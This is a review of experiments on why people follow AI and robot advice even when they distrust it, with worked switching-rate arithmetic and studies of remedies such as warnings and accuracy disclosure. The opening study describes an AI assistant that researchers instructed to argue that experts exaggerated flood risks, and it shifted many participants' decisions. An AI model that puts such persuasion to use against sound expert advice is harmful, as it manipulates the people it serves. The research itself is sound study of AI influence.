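An argument can change people's opinions without changing their decisions, so Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang measured both in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting aside money for risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. The researchers had instructed an AI assistant to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks. Participants questioned the assistant, then answered again.

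The assistant's tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used greetings, praise and emojis. The assistant also either did or did not tailor its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization. Every version used the same arguments.

| | Neutral | Neutral, tailored | Warm | Warm, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | 11.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
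| Switched from approval to rejection, share of all participants | 40% | 38% | 41% | 44% |
| The same, share of those who first approved | 60% | 54% | 58% | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most, and adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it less persuasive. But neither addition had a detectable effect on decisions. In every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, while only 11 of the 116 who had first rejected it later approved it.

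Yazan and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant's warmth or tailoring worked through trust. Neither detectably changed participants' trust, so trust is unlikely to explain their effects. This finding is about the assistant's style and does not show that the assistant persuaded people whether or not they trusted it. Participants who gave it higher ratings on a scale of "competent trust" were more likely to reject the budget. Despite the scale's name, participants rated whether the assistant was honest, unbiased and a source of integrity, not whether it was competent.

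After deciding, participants gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 on this scale, so as a group they did not distrust the assistant. Switching was also fairly easy, because participants knew nothing else about the city, the assistant spoke last, and the researchers had told it to encourage people to reconsider the budget.

However, participants who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant, even though they rated it lower on honesty. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants may have used its advice strategically without thinking highly of it, or may have overestimated their ability to judge it. They tested neither explanation, and participants who trusted the assistant less did not necessarily distrust it.

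### Reasons people share and decisions they don't

People might be more willing to hear an unwelcome recommendation if they agree with the reasons for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and read three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that fitted the participant's values and cited those values as the reason. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

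Participants said they would consult the third adviser in 40% of cases, and the other two in 31% and 29%. This preference disappeared when they picked advisers for new tasks. They also became more cautious as the advisers' role grew, rejecting all three in 12% of cases when they only had to consult one, but in 38% when the adviser would act for them.

These results show which advisers people want to hear from, but not whose advice they follow, because participants never had to decide a dilemma themselves. The researchers inferred the "opposite" option from the questionnaire, so it may sometimes have been the one the participant preferred. The results do suggest that people expect less of an adviser they can ignore than of one that acts for them, so they might listen to arguments from a machine they distrust.

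### Going along with a group of robots

People can also go along with others without being persuaded. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants gave that answer about a third of the time, although the right one was easy to see, and some said afterwards that they had known the group was wrong.

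Psychologists distinguish this public compliance from a real change of belief. Someone who complies to avoid standing out should return to their own answer in private, while someone who thinks the group knows better should still give the group's answer. Compliance is therefore the more obvious way for a machine to influence people who don't believe it.

Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated Asch's procedure with three small humanoid robots. Adults gave in to a group of people but not to the robots, while children aged seven to nine did give in to the robots. The children's accuracy fell from 87% alone to 75% with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. They may have wanted to fit in or thought the robots could see something they had missed.

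The adults may have resisted because the right answer was obvious. *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons et al., 2018) used a game without objectively correct answers, which 30 adults played alongside three robots. Participants who saw the robots' choices changed their own to match in 29% of the relevant rounds. Those who could not see them made the same change 6% of the time, so the robots' influence was about 23 percentage points.

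At first, participants went along with the robots about as often as Asch's participants went along with people, but many stopped after the robots made a clearly wrong choice. Salomons and colleagues attribute this to lost trust. If they're right, the robots' influence depended on participants seeing some value in the robots' choices, and social pressure alone was not enough to keep people following robots they had come to distrust.

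Social pressure may still have contributed. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (2021), a later experiment by the same group, found that people changed their answers more often when they knew that all the robots disagreed with them. Those who reported feeling more pressure also changed their answers more often. But people who feel pressure often doubt their own answers too, so the correlation doesn't show which came first.

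Most machines that give advice may put less pressure on people than a group of robots does. In the drone experiment, participants gave way to a machine that answered in a text box almost as often as to a talking humanoid. Any social pressure they felt didn't depend much on a face or a voice.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. They argue that this is hard to explain if participants had only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

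### Obedience and blame

People might obey a robot with authority even if they see no point in the task. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier et al., 2013), either a person or a small humanoid robot told participants to rename computer files by hand, a tedious job that lasted up to 80 minutes, and urged them to continue if they tried to stop. About 46% of the participants with the robot kept going to the end, compared with 86% of those with the person.

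Participants often protested, so the robot probably hadn't convinced them that the job was worthwhile. But they may have been obeying the researchers who put the robot in charge, and there were only 27 participants. They could also carry out a pointless instruction without believing anything the robot said, whereas following a machine's diagnosis or directions usually means relying on it to be right.

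People may also follow a machine to protect themselves from blame. Suppose a doctor doubts an AI system that her hospital recommends. If she overrules it and is wrong, her mistake may be harder to defend than one she made by following it. She could therefore follow the system despite her doubts, as long as her colleagues trust it.

This is still a hypothesis. Ullrich and colleagues suggested something similar but did not test it, and participants in most of these experiments had little reason to fear blame for a wrong answer. A good test would use people who had already rated a machine poorly. Half would decide in private and half in front of a supervisor who could see the machine's recommendation. If the second group followed the recommendation more often, especially when they thought the supervisor trusted the machine, that would support the hypothesis.

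### When following is less work

People who distrust a machine may still follow it because finding a better answer isn't worth the effort. Suppose a woman would be right 70% of the time if she spent ten minutes on a question, and thinks the machine is right 60% of the time. If a right answer is worth *v* to her and ten minutes of work costs her *c*, she should do the work only if

0.70*v* − *c* > 0.60*v*, which means *c* < 0.10*v*

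If avoiding the work is worth more to her than a tenth of the value of a right answer, she does better to follow the machine, even though she trusts it less than herself. This reasoning may explain some of the behaviour of the graduate students who used AI late at night. It also implies that people will rely on a machine less when more depends on being right.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this prediction as part of five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some also had access to answers from an AI model that was almost always wrong on these questions. In the first four experiments (1a to 3), this group could choose whether to ask for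 the model's answer, but in the last (4) it appeared automatically.

In three of the experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
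| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped declining to answer, and they got far fewer questions right than people without it. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random, so some people must have given up right answers they would have reached on their own.

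Experiment 2 also asked participants how confident they were in each answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 30 without the AI and 76 with it when nothing was at stake, and 38 and 74 when money was. Part of the gap could come from people without the AI who declined and then reported low confidence. But they declined only 17% of the questions without stakes, and even if their confidence was zero every time, the average for the other questions would have been only 30/0.83, or about 36. (The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents these confidence figures together with the fall in declining from 44% to 3%, which comes from experiment 1b.)

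Stakes made people rely on the AI somewhat less. In experiment 2 they asked for its answer to 4.9 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.4 without stakes, and in experiment 3 the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. They also got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did. (A sentence about experiment 4 says that stakes improved accuracy only when AI was unavailable, but the figures show that they did so only when it was available.)

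The effect of stakes fits the idea that people follow a machine to save effort. But saving effort can't easily explain why so few people declined to answer, since leaving a question blank takes less work than asking an AI and copying its answer. Participants may have felt they ought to give an answer, in which case copying the AI's was the easiest way to do it. They may also have believed the AI.

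With money at stake, a person should answer only if they think they are more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with the AI were 74% confident on average, so most of them probably thought answering was a good bet. But in experiment 3, participants with the AI and stakes were right 16% of the time, declined to answer 8% of the time and were wrong 76% of the time. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for participants without the AI.

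Marcoccia and colleagues argue that using the AI can't have been sensible delegation, since it was usually wrong. But the participants don't seem to have known that. When the researchers tried the same questions on more advanced models, those models often answered all but the hardest one correctly, so someone who had used them could reasonably have expected this one to give the correct colour of a cartoon turtle.

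The experiments therefore don't show people following a machine they distrust. The researchers didn't measure trust, and they list it among several possible explanations for why people stopped declining. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, it reached people who wouldn't have asked for it, and some of them may have distrusted it. But participants in experiments 2 and 3 asked for it on most questions, so there can't have been many such people.

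Marcoccia and colleagues compare the effect of stakes with Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's (2000) finding that people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy. That finding also limits the blame hypothesis. If people expect others to judge them on accuracy, the prospect of blame may make them check the machine more carefully. It should encourage them to follow a machine they distrust mainly when others would criticise them for overruling it.

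### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for a similar pattern, in which people adopt an AI's answer with little thought of their own. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports experiments based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

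Participants could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. According to a summary by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. The Next Web reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

That figure overstates the assistant's influence if the assistant suggested the tempting answer, because many people give that answer without help. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the assistant misled people.

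"Surrender" is also a loaded word. Following the assistant may have been reasonable, because participants couldn't know when the researchers had set it to give a wrong answer. Consistent with this, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

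## When following a distrusted machine helps and when it harms

People may follow a machine they distrust because they anchor on its recommendation, it gives a good argument, or following it saves effort. This improves their decisions if it corrects mistakes more often than it replaces right answers with wrong ones.

Whether following a machine helps or harms people depends on which recommendations they follow, not just how many. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They get every answer right if they override it only when it is wrong, but a third right if they override it only when it is right.

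### Mistakes corrected and right answers abandoned

Nearly all of a machine's effect on accuracy comes from disagreements. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the person's first answer was right. If there are only two options, the change in accuracy across those disagreements is

change = (1 − *p*) × RAIR − *p* × (1 − RSR)

RAIR is how often the person switches when their first answer was wrong, and 1 − RSR is how often they switch when it was right. The formula therefore subtracts the right answers they abandon from the mistakes they correct. Someone who is right in 75% of disagreements is right three times as often as they are wrong, so the advice helps only if they are more than three times as likely to switch when they are wrong as when they are right.

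Trust does not appear in the formula, so distrusting the machine matters only if it changes how often the person switches. If distrust halves both switching rates, it halves the effect of the advice, which means half the harm from a bad machine and half the benefit from a good one.

The formula also gives both kinds of error equal weight, though one is often more serious than the other. In the drone experiments, Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less likely to reverse their answer after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. If abandoning a right answer does twice as much harm as correcting a mistake does good, the second term should be doubled.

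### The same switching rates with different machines

Holbrook and colleagues did not give separate switching rates for right and wrong first answers, but the published figures from their first experiment are enough to estimate them. Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they switched 58.3% of the time and ended up with 53.8% right. The robot disagreed at random, so suppose that 72.1% of their first answers were also right in those trials. Then

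switched from a right answer = (0.583 + 0.721 − 0.538) / 2 = 0.383

switched from a wrong answer = 0.583 − 0.383 = 0.200

These are shares of all disagreements. Dividing them by the shares of right and wrong first answers shows that participants switched 53% of the time when they were right (0.383/0.721) and 72% of the time when they were wrong (0.200/0.279). These rates give almost the same odds ratio as the researchers' own regression, in which the odds of reversing a wrong answer were about 2.3 times the odds of reversing a right one.

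The calculation doesn't work for the second experiment, where it implies that participants switched more often when their first answer was right (70%) than when it was wrong (62%). The regression found the opposite. The figures would agree with the regression only if more than 75% of first answers had been right when the robot disagreed, compared with 65% overall. One of the figures may not mean what it appears to mean.

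The participants in the first experiment were somewhat better than chance at choosing when to switch to the machine's answer. If they had switched equally often whether their first answer was right or wrong, their accuracy would have fallen to 46%. But their first answer was right in most of the disagreements, so they still lost more right answers than they gained.

With a better machine, the same behaviour would have helped them. Imagine a person who is right 70% of the time alone and switches at the rates calculated above, and a machine whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the person's accuracy after advice is

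0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.72 − 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.53 = 0.86

| Machine's accuracy | Person's accuracy after advice | Better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 70% |
| 60% | 68% | 70% |
| 63% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 74% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% | 90% |

The advice neither helps nor harms when the machine is right about 63% of the time. A machine that is right 65% of the time is less accurate than the person but still raises their accuracy to 71%, because they are more likely to switch when they are wrong than when they are right. Someone who switched equally often in both cases would benefit only from a machine more accurate than they are.

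Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment on predicting students' results seems close to that last case, since the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Collins points out that in the conditions where participants followed wrong advice less often, they also followed right advice less often, so relying on the AI was "largely a wash".

The break-even point of 63% depends only on the ratio between the two switching rates. The rates came from people who thought well of the robot and never learned whether it was right. People who distrusted it would probably switch less, but if both rates fell by the same proportion, the break-even point would stay the same.

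The result would change if the person and the machine tended to make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that this can happen when both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. Suppose the machine is right 65% of the time, but its errors overlap with the person's so much that they disagree on 25 questions in 100 instead of 44. The machine is right on 10 of those 25 questions and the person is right on the other 15. With the same switching rates, the person's accuracy falls from 70% to about 69% instead of rising to 71%.

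### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Advice can improve people's decisions and still leave them worse off than if they had followed the machine every time. In the table, this happens with the machine that is right 90% of the time. It also happens often in experiments, according to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

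A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy and quality, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, on which 1 means that two groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation. They calculated 370 such effects, comparing people who used AI with people alone and with either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

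| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With the better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| With the better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| With the better of the two, people better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| With the better of the two, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

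In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the combination did better on average, but this could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 effects came from these tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation often includes routine parts that AI can take over, while in most decision tasks the person and the AI both answer the whole question and the person then makes the final choice.

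The right comparison depends on the alternative. If a hospital could let an AI diagnose patients by itself, it should check whether adding a doctor makes the diagnoses worse. If the law requires a doctor to decide, comparing the combination with doctors alone is more useful. The stricter comparison, with whichever of the person or the machine scored higher alone, is also slightly biased against combinations, because a score picked after the experiment for being higher tends to be partly luck.

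People and AI together did better than either alone when people were stronger at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On images of birds, the AI's accuracy was again 73%, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

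The switching rates from the drone experiment offer a rough check on this explanation. If both tasks had two options and the errors were unrelated, those rates would give 71% accuracy for the reviews, close to the real result, but only 79% for the birds. So people seem to have been much better at deciding when to switch answers in the task they were good at, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. But part of the general pattern can appear without any such difference. The person in the table switches at the same rates throughout, and still does better than either the person or the machine alone when the machine is right between 63% and 80% of the time, and worse than the machine when it is right more often than that.

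Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test distrust as a factor, so these results aren't direct evidence about it. They also don't show that people generally follow AI too much, since people can do worse than a good AI by following it too little, as the radiologists did when they underweighted accurate predictions.

### Later analyses

The average loss varies across groups of studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about people overseeing AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023.

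In a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments with newer, generative AI systems, few of them included in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 effects in 420 papers), but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This loss shrank to −0.20 when the researchers excluded unusual experiments.

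Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the estimate of the loss is based on a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the research. The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage in what they call a sanity check. A second AI agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to include and 83% of those about full papers.

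*AutoAnalysis* gives another possible reason why decision and creation tasks differ. In the newer experiments, AI alone did clearly better than people on decisions, but about as well as people on creation. A human-AI combination can fall further short of its better member when that member is far ahead, so the kind of task may matter partly because of how good the AI is at it.

The usual experiments may also underestimate how well people would work with AI after some practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Without such feedback, people can't find out whether their distrust is justified, or on which kinds of question it is.

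Conditions with feedback had a better average result (*g* = 0.12) than those without (*g* = −0.17), though the evidence for a difference was tentative. The evidence was stronger when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. The averages also include early trials, before anyone had learned much, which could hide some of the benefit of feedback.

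### Trivia teams that could mute their AI

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), people using AI did better than people or AI alone. In 24 trivia matches, 23 experienced players formed teams and worked with 16 AI agents. The agents had nicknames such as "Magicarp", and the players knew nothing about them at first. Before each round, every team chose two agents.

Teams made two kinds of decisions about relying on AI during the matches. On some questions, an agent could answer for its team without asking, and a wrong answer shut the team out of the question. Teams could prevent this by muting an agent for the rest of the game. The researchers recorded 387 of these delegation decisions. On the other questions, the team agreed on an initial answer, saw both agents' suggestions with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. These questions produced 1,440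 adoption decisions.

| On the questions with suggestions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its AI agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of its two agents on each question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

Teams adopted a right answer from an AI agent in 94% of the cases in which they could have used one, and the agents misled them in only 1.7% of the cases in which their first answer was right. These results look far better than the switching in the drone experiment, partly because the 1.7% is a share of all right first answers, including the many that the agents agreed with, where teams had no wrong advice to resist. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time.

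The type of question probably helped them too. A player who can't remember a name may recognise it when an AI suggests it, or see how it fits a clue. Nobody in the drone experiment could check the robot's answer like this, because the picture's symbol had already disappeared. The trivia writers also chose questions on which people and AI had different strengths, so they made fewer of the same errors. No group discussed its answers a second time without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra discussion.

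An AI agent that repeats a team's mistake can also do harm by making the team more likely to reject good advice from another agent. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

People can distrust a machine in one role and still use it in another. In one match, an agent interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it. Teams still saw a muted agent's suggestions on the other questions, where they could reject bad ones before losing points. A machine too unreliable to act alone can therefore still be a useful adviser. Gor and colleagues' main results don't separate muted agents from the others, so they don't show how much this advice helped.

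Muting the agents seems to have helped. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points per game than they would have without muting. The ninth was a strong team that muted its agents too readily. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, sometimes after the agent had already lost the team points. The estimates are uncertain because nobody knows whether a player would have answered correctly if an agent had stayed quiet.

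### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

The formula counts only decisions that people make with advice, but bad advice can affect later decisions too. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a medical task. Participants looked at images of fictitious tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether the patient had a disease. The rule was to go by the more common colour. An AI labelled every image correctly except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones (or the reverse, for half of the participants), which it always got wrong.

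People without the AI made few mistakes, even on these images. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 images in the first part of the second experiment, so it was less accurate than the people it was advising. Following its advice could therefore correct only a few mistakes, but could change many right answers to wrong ones.

| Errors on the images the AI got wrong | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
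| Experiment 2, AI then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, no AI in either part | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, no AI then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed. In experiment 2, their error rate fell by about half but remained well above that of the group that never had the AI. In experiment 3, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who did the task alone first had no obvious protection, since they made just as many errors once they had the AI.

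The bias also spread to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which participants saw only without the AI. In experiment 2, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of five such images in line with its bias, compared with 2.2 for those who hadn't. These images had no right answer, so the difference wasn't an error, but it suggests that some participants had learned a slightly different rule by using the AI.

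Many participants knew they had reason to distrust the AI. In experiment 3, 81% said they had noticed mistakes in its recommendations. How accurate they thought it was had almost no relation to how many of its errors they made (a correlation of 0.06), although the two were clearly related in the earlier experiments. But they answered these questions at the end, so some may have noticed the mistakes only after making many of them.

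After the AI was removed in experiment 2, the average error rate was 18%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. This spread suggests that some people repeated the AI's mistakes on most of the images while many others repeated few or none. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants had learned the AI's rule, or needed time to start examining the images carefully again. The unassisted part came immediately after the assisted one, so the experiments don't show whether the errors would last for days.

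### Many people following one machine

Even when a machine helps each person, it can harm a group by leading everyone to make the same errors. Majority votes are often more accurate than individuals because people make different mistakes. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), this works only if each person does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated.

Suppose five people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The majority will be right 84% of the time. Now let all five consult the same machine, which is also right 70% of the time, and switch at the rates from the drone experiment. Each of them improves to 74%, as the earlier table shows. But when the machine is wrong, it misleads several of them at once:

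| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 70% | 30% |
| Each person right | 92% | 33% |
| Majority right | 99.5% | 20% |

With the machine, the majority is right 76% of the time overall, eight percentage points less than without it. Using the machine improves an individual's accuracy if the machine is right more than about 63% of the time, but it improves the accuracy of a five-person majority vote only if the machine is right more than about 80% of the time. When the machine's accuracy is between those figures, each person has a good reason to use it, even though the majority would be right more often if nobody did.

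Averages of numerical estimates have the same problem. In the earlier example, a person with a typical error of 10 did best by giving a machine with a typical error of 20 a weight of 0.2. If 100 people with unrelated errors averaged their estimates without the machine, their errors would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of 1. If they all gave the same machine a weight of 0.2 before averaging, its error would contribute 0.2 × 20 = 4, however many people took part, and the typical error of the average would rise to about 4.1. A doubtful machine can therefore make a group's average much less accurate even if nobody gives it much weight.

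Using different machines would help if their errors were unrelated. If each of the five voters consulted a different machine with 70% accuracy, the majority would be right 89% of the time. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that models from different companies tend to be wrong together. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites as typical of human forecasters.

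This correlation probably overstates how much the models' weaknesses have in common. An error here is the difference between the forecast and what happened, so an event that nobody could have predicted counts as an error for all three. Even two perfect forecasters, who always gave the true probability, would have identical errors. The lower correlation for humans suggests that surprises don't explain all of it, but a fairer comparison would give humans and models the same questions.

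Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. He took 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and checked whether the community's forecasts had moved towards the models'. They had, but he couldn't detect any movement beyond what he would expect as forecasters learned more about the likely outcome. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate than the models, so its members had less reason than most people to follow the models' forecasts.

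## What reduces harmful following

A good remedy has to make people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject correct advice much more often. Researchers have tested several remedies, but not all the experiments measured both effects well.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026) reused the tissue-sample task from their earlier experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In this task, the AI is always wrong about one kind of image, and people later continue without the AI.

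In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the second and third, run online with 198 and 243 people, everyone read that AI can reduce human error, and some also read a warning that it can be biased and make mistakes.

| Errors on the kind of image the AI got wrong | With the AI | After its removal |
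|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1, told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2, warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, warning but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people warned about errors followed the wrong advice about half as often. The third experiment repeated the second with an extra group that never had the AI, but the warning made no detectable difference while the AI was on.

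Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people in the third experiment once the AI was gone. They base this on the warned group no longer differing detectably from people who never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ detectably from each other, so this is weak evidence. Their conclusion that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct" has the same weakness.

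The warnings did little to stop people using correct advice. In the third experiment, the hardest images on which the AI was right were those with 40% dark cells. People without the AI got 13% of these wrong. Among people with the AI, those who weren't warned got 3% wrong and those who were warned got 5% wrong. But this task hardly tests the harm of rejecting correct advice, because people could do most of it almost perfectly on their own.

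### Telling people to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau used harder images, so correct advice had more chance to help. They told one group that the AI was very good but could make some errors, and that participants should use it. They told the other group the same, but also advised them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They added that some errors might be obvious, and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest.

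The instruction slightly reduced the benefit of right advice and gave people no clear protection from wrong advice. Right advice raised participants' ability to tell the two kinds of image apart (d′, a signal detection measure) by 1.5 in the neutral group and 1.4 in the sceptical group, a small but statistically clear difference. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.68 in the neutral group and 0.64 in the sceptical group, a difference that could be due to chance.

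Peters and Scharlau say in their abstract that the sceptical instruction worsened performance, but in their discussion they say performance did not change, apart from a small tendency to worsen. The second description fits the data better. The overall improvement with advice was 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the sceptical group, with overlapping margins of error, and the groups switched to the AI's answer about equally often. Only one of the four versions of the experiment showed the expected benefit.

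A single instruction to be sceptical didn't help in this experiment. But the two groups also reported similar levels of trust and distrust, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people became more distrustful.

Several differences in design could explain why warnings looked better in the tissue experiments:

- **What the comparison group knew.** Peters and Scharlau told both groups that the AI could make errors. In the second tissue experiment, the unwarned group read only about AI's benefits, so the warning gave the other group new information.
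- **How well people did alone.** Someone who doubts the AI has to fall back on their own judgment. This was nearly always right for the tissue samples, but right only about two-thirds of the time for the harder images.
- **Where the errors fell.** The tissue AI was always wrong about the same kind of image, so a suspicious person could learn when to ignore it. The other AI's errors were random.

None of these explains why the warning worked in the second tissue experiment but not in the third, which used the same task and the same message. Participants saw the message only once, and some may not have taken it in. In the second experiment, 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed AI errors, compared with 82% of the others. In the third, the figures were 85% and 81%. The second experiment may also have overestimated the effect by chance.

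Repeating a warning might help. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer reduced overreliance on a language model, and they suggest it may have worked because it stayed visible throughout.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

A general warning leaves people to guess how bad the machine is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave people an exact figure for this. Their 545 American participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying.

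Each participant guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guesses (from GPT-4) and chose whether to keep their own or switch. The researchers selected the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five, and told half the participants how accurate it was.

| AI's accuracy | Told? | First guesses right | Switched to AI | Final guesses right |
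|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

People who didn't know they had the worst adviser ended up 4.6 percentage points less accurate than they had been alone. Those who did know were about as accurate as they had been alone. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this as recovering people's own ability, but both groups got about 25% of their final guesses right. The informed group had made worse first guesses, before anyone saw the AI's accuracy, and so had fewer right answers to lose. The fall in switching, from 21.5% to 13.6%, is better evidence that disclosure helped.

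Disclosure also did well on the second test. It didn't detectably reduce people's use of the best adviser, and they gained about ten points from that adviser whether or not they knew its accuracy. The researchers attribute this to people's expectations. Participants who weren't told the accuracy thought, on average, that their adviser was right about three of the five transcripts, whichever adviser they had. Disclosure therefore corrected an overestimate for the two weaker advisers and confirmed what people already thought about the best one. By the same reasoning, disclosure should make people use an adviser more if it is better than they expect, but the experiment didn't include such an adviser.

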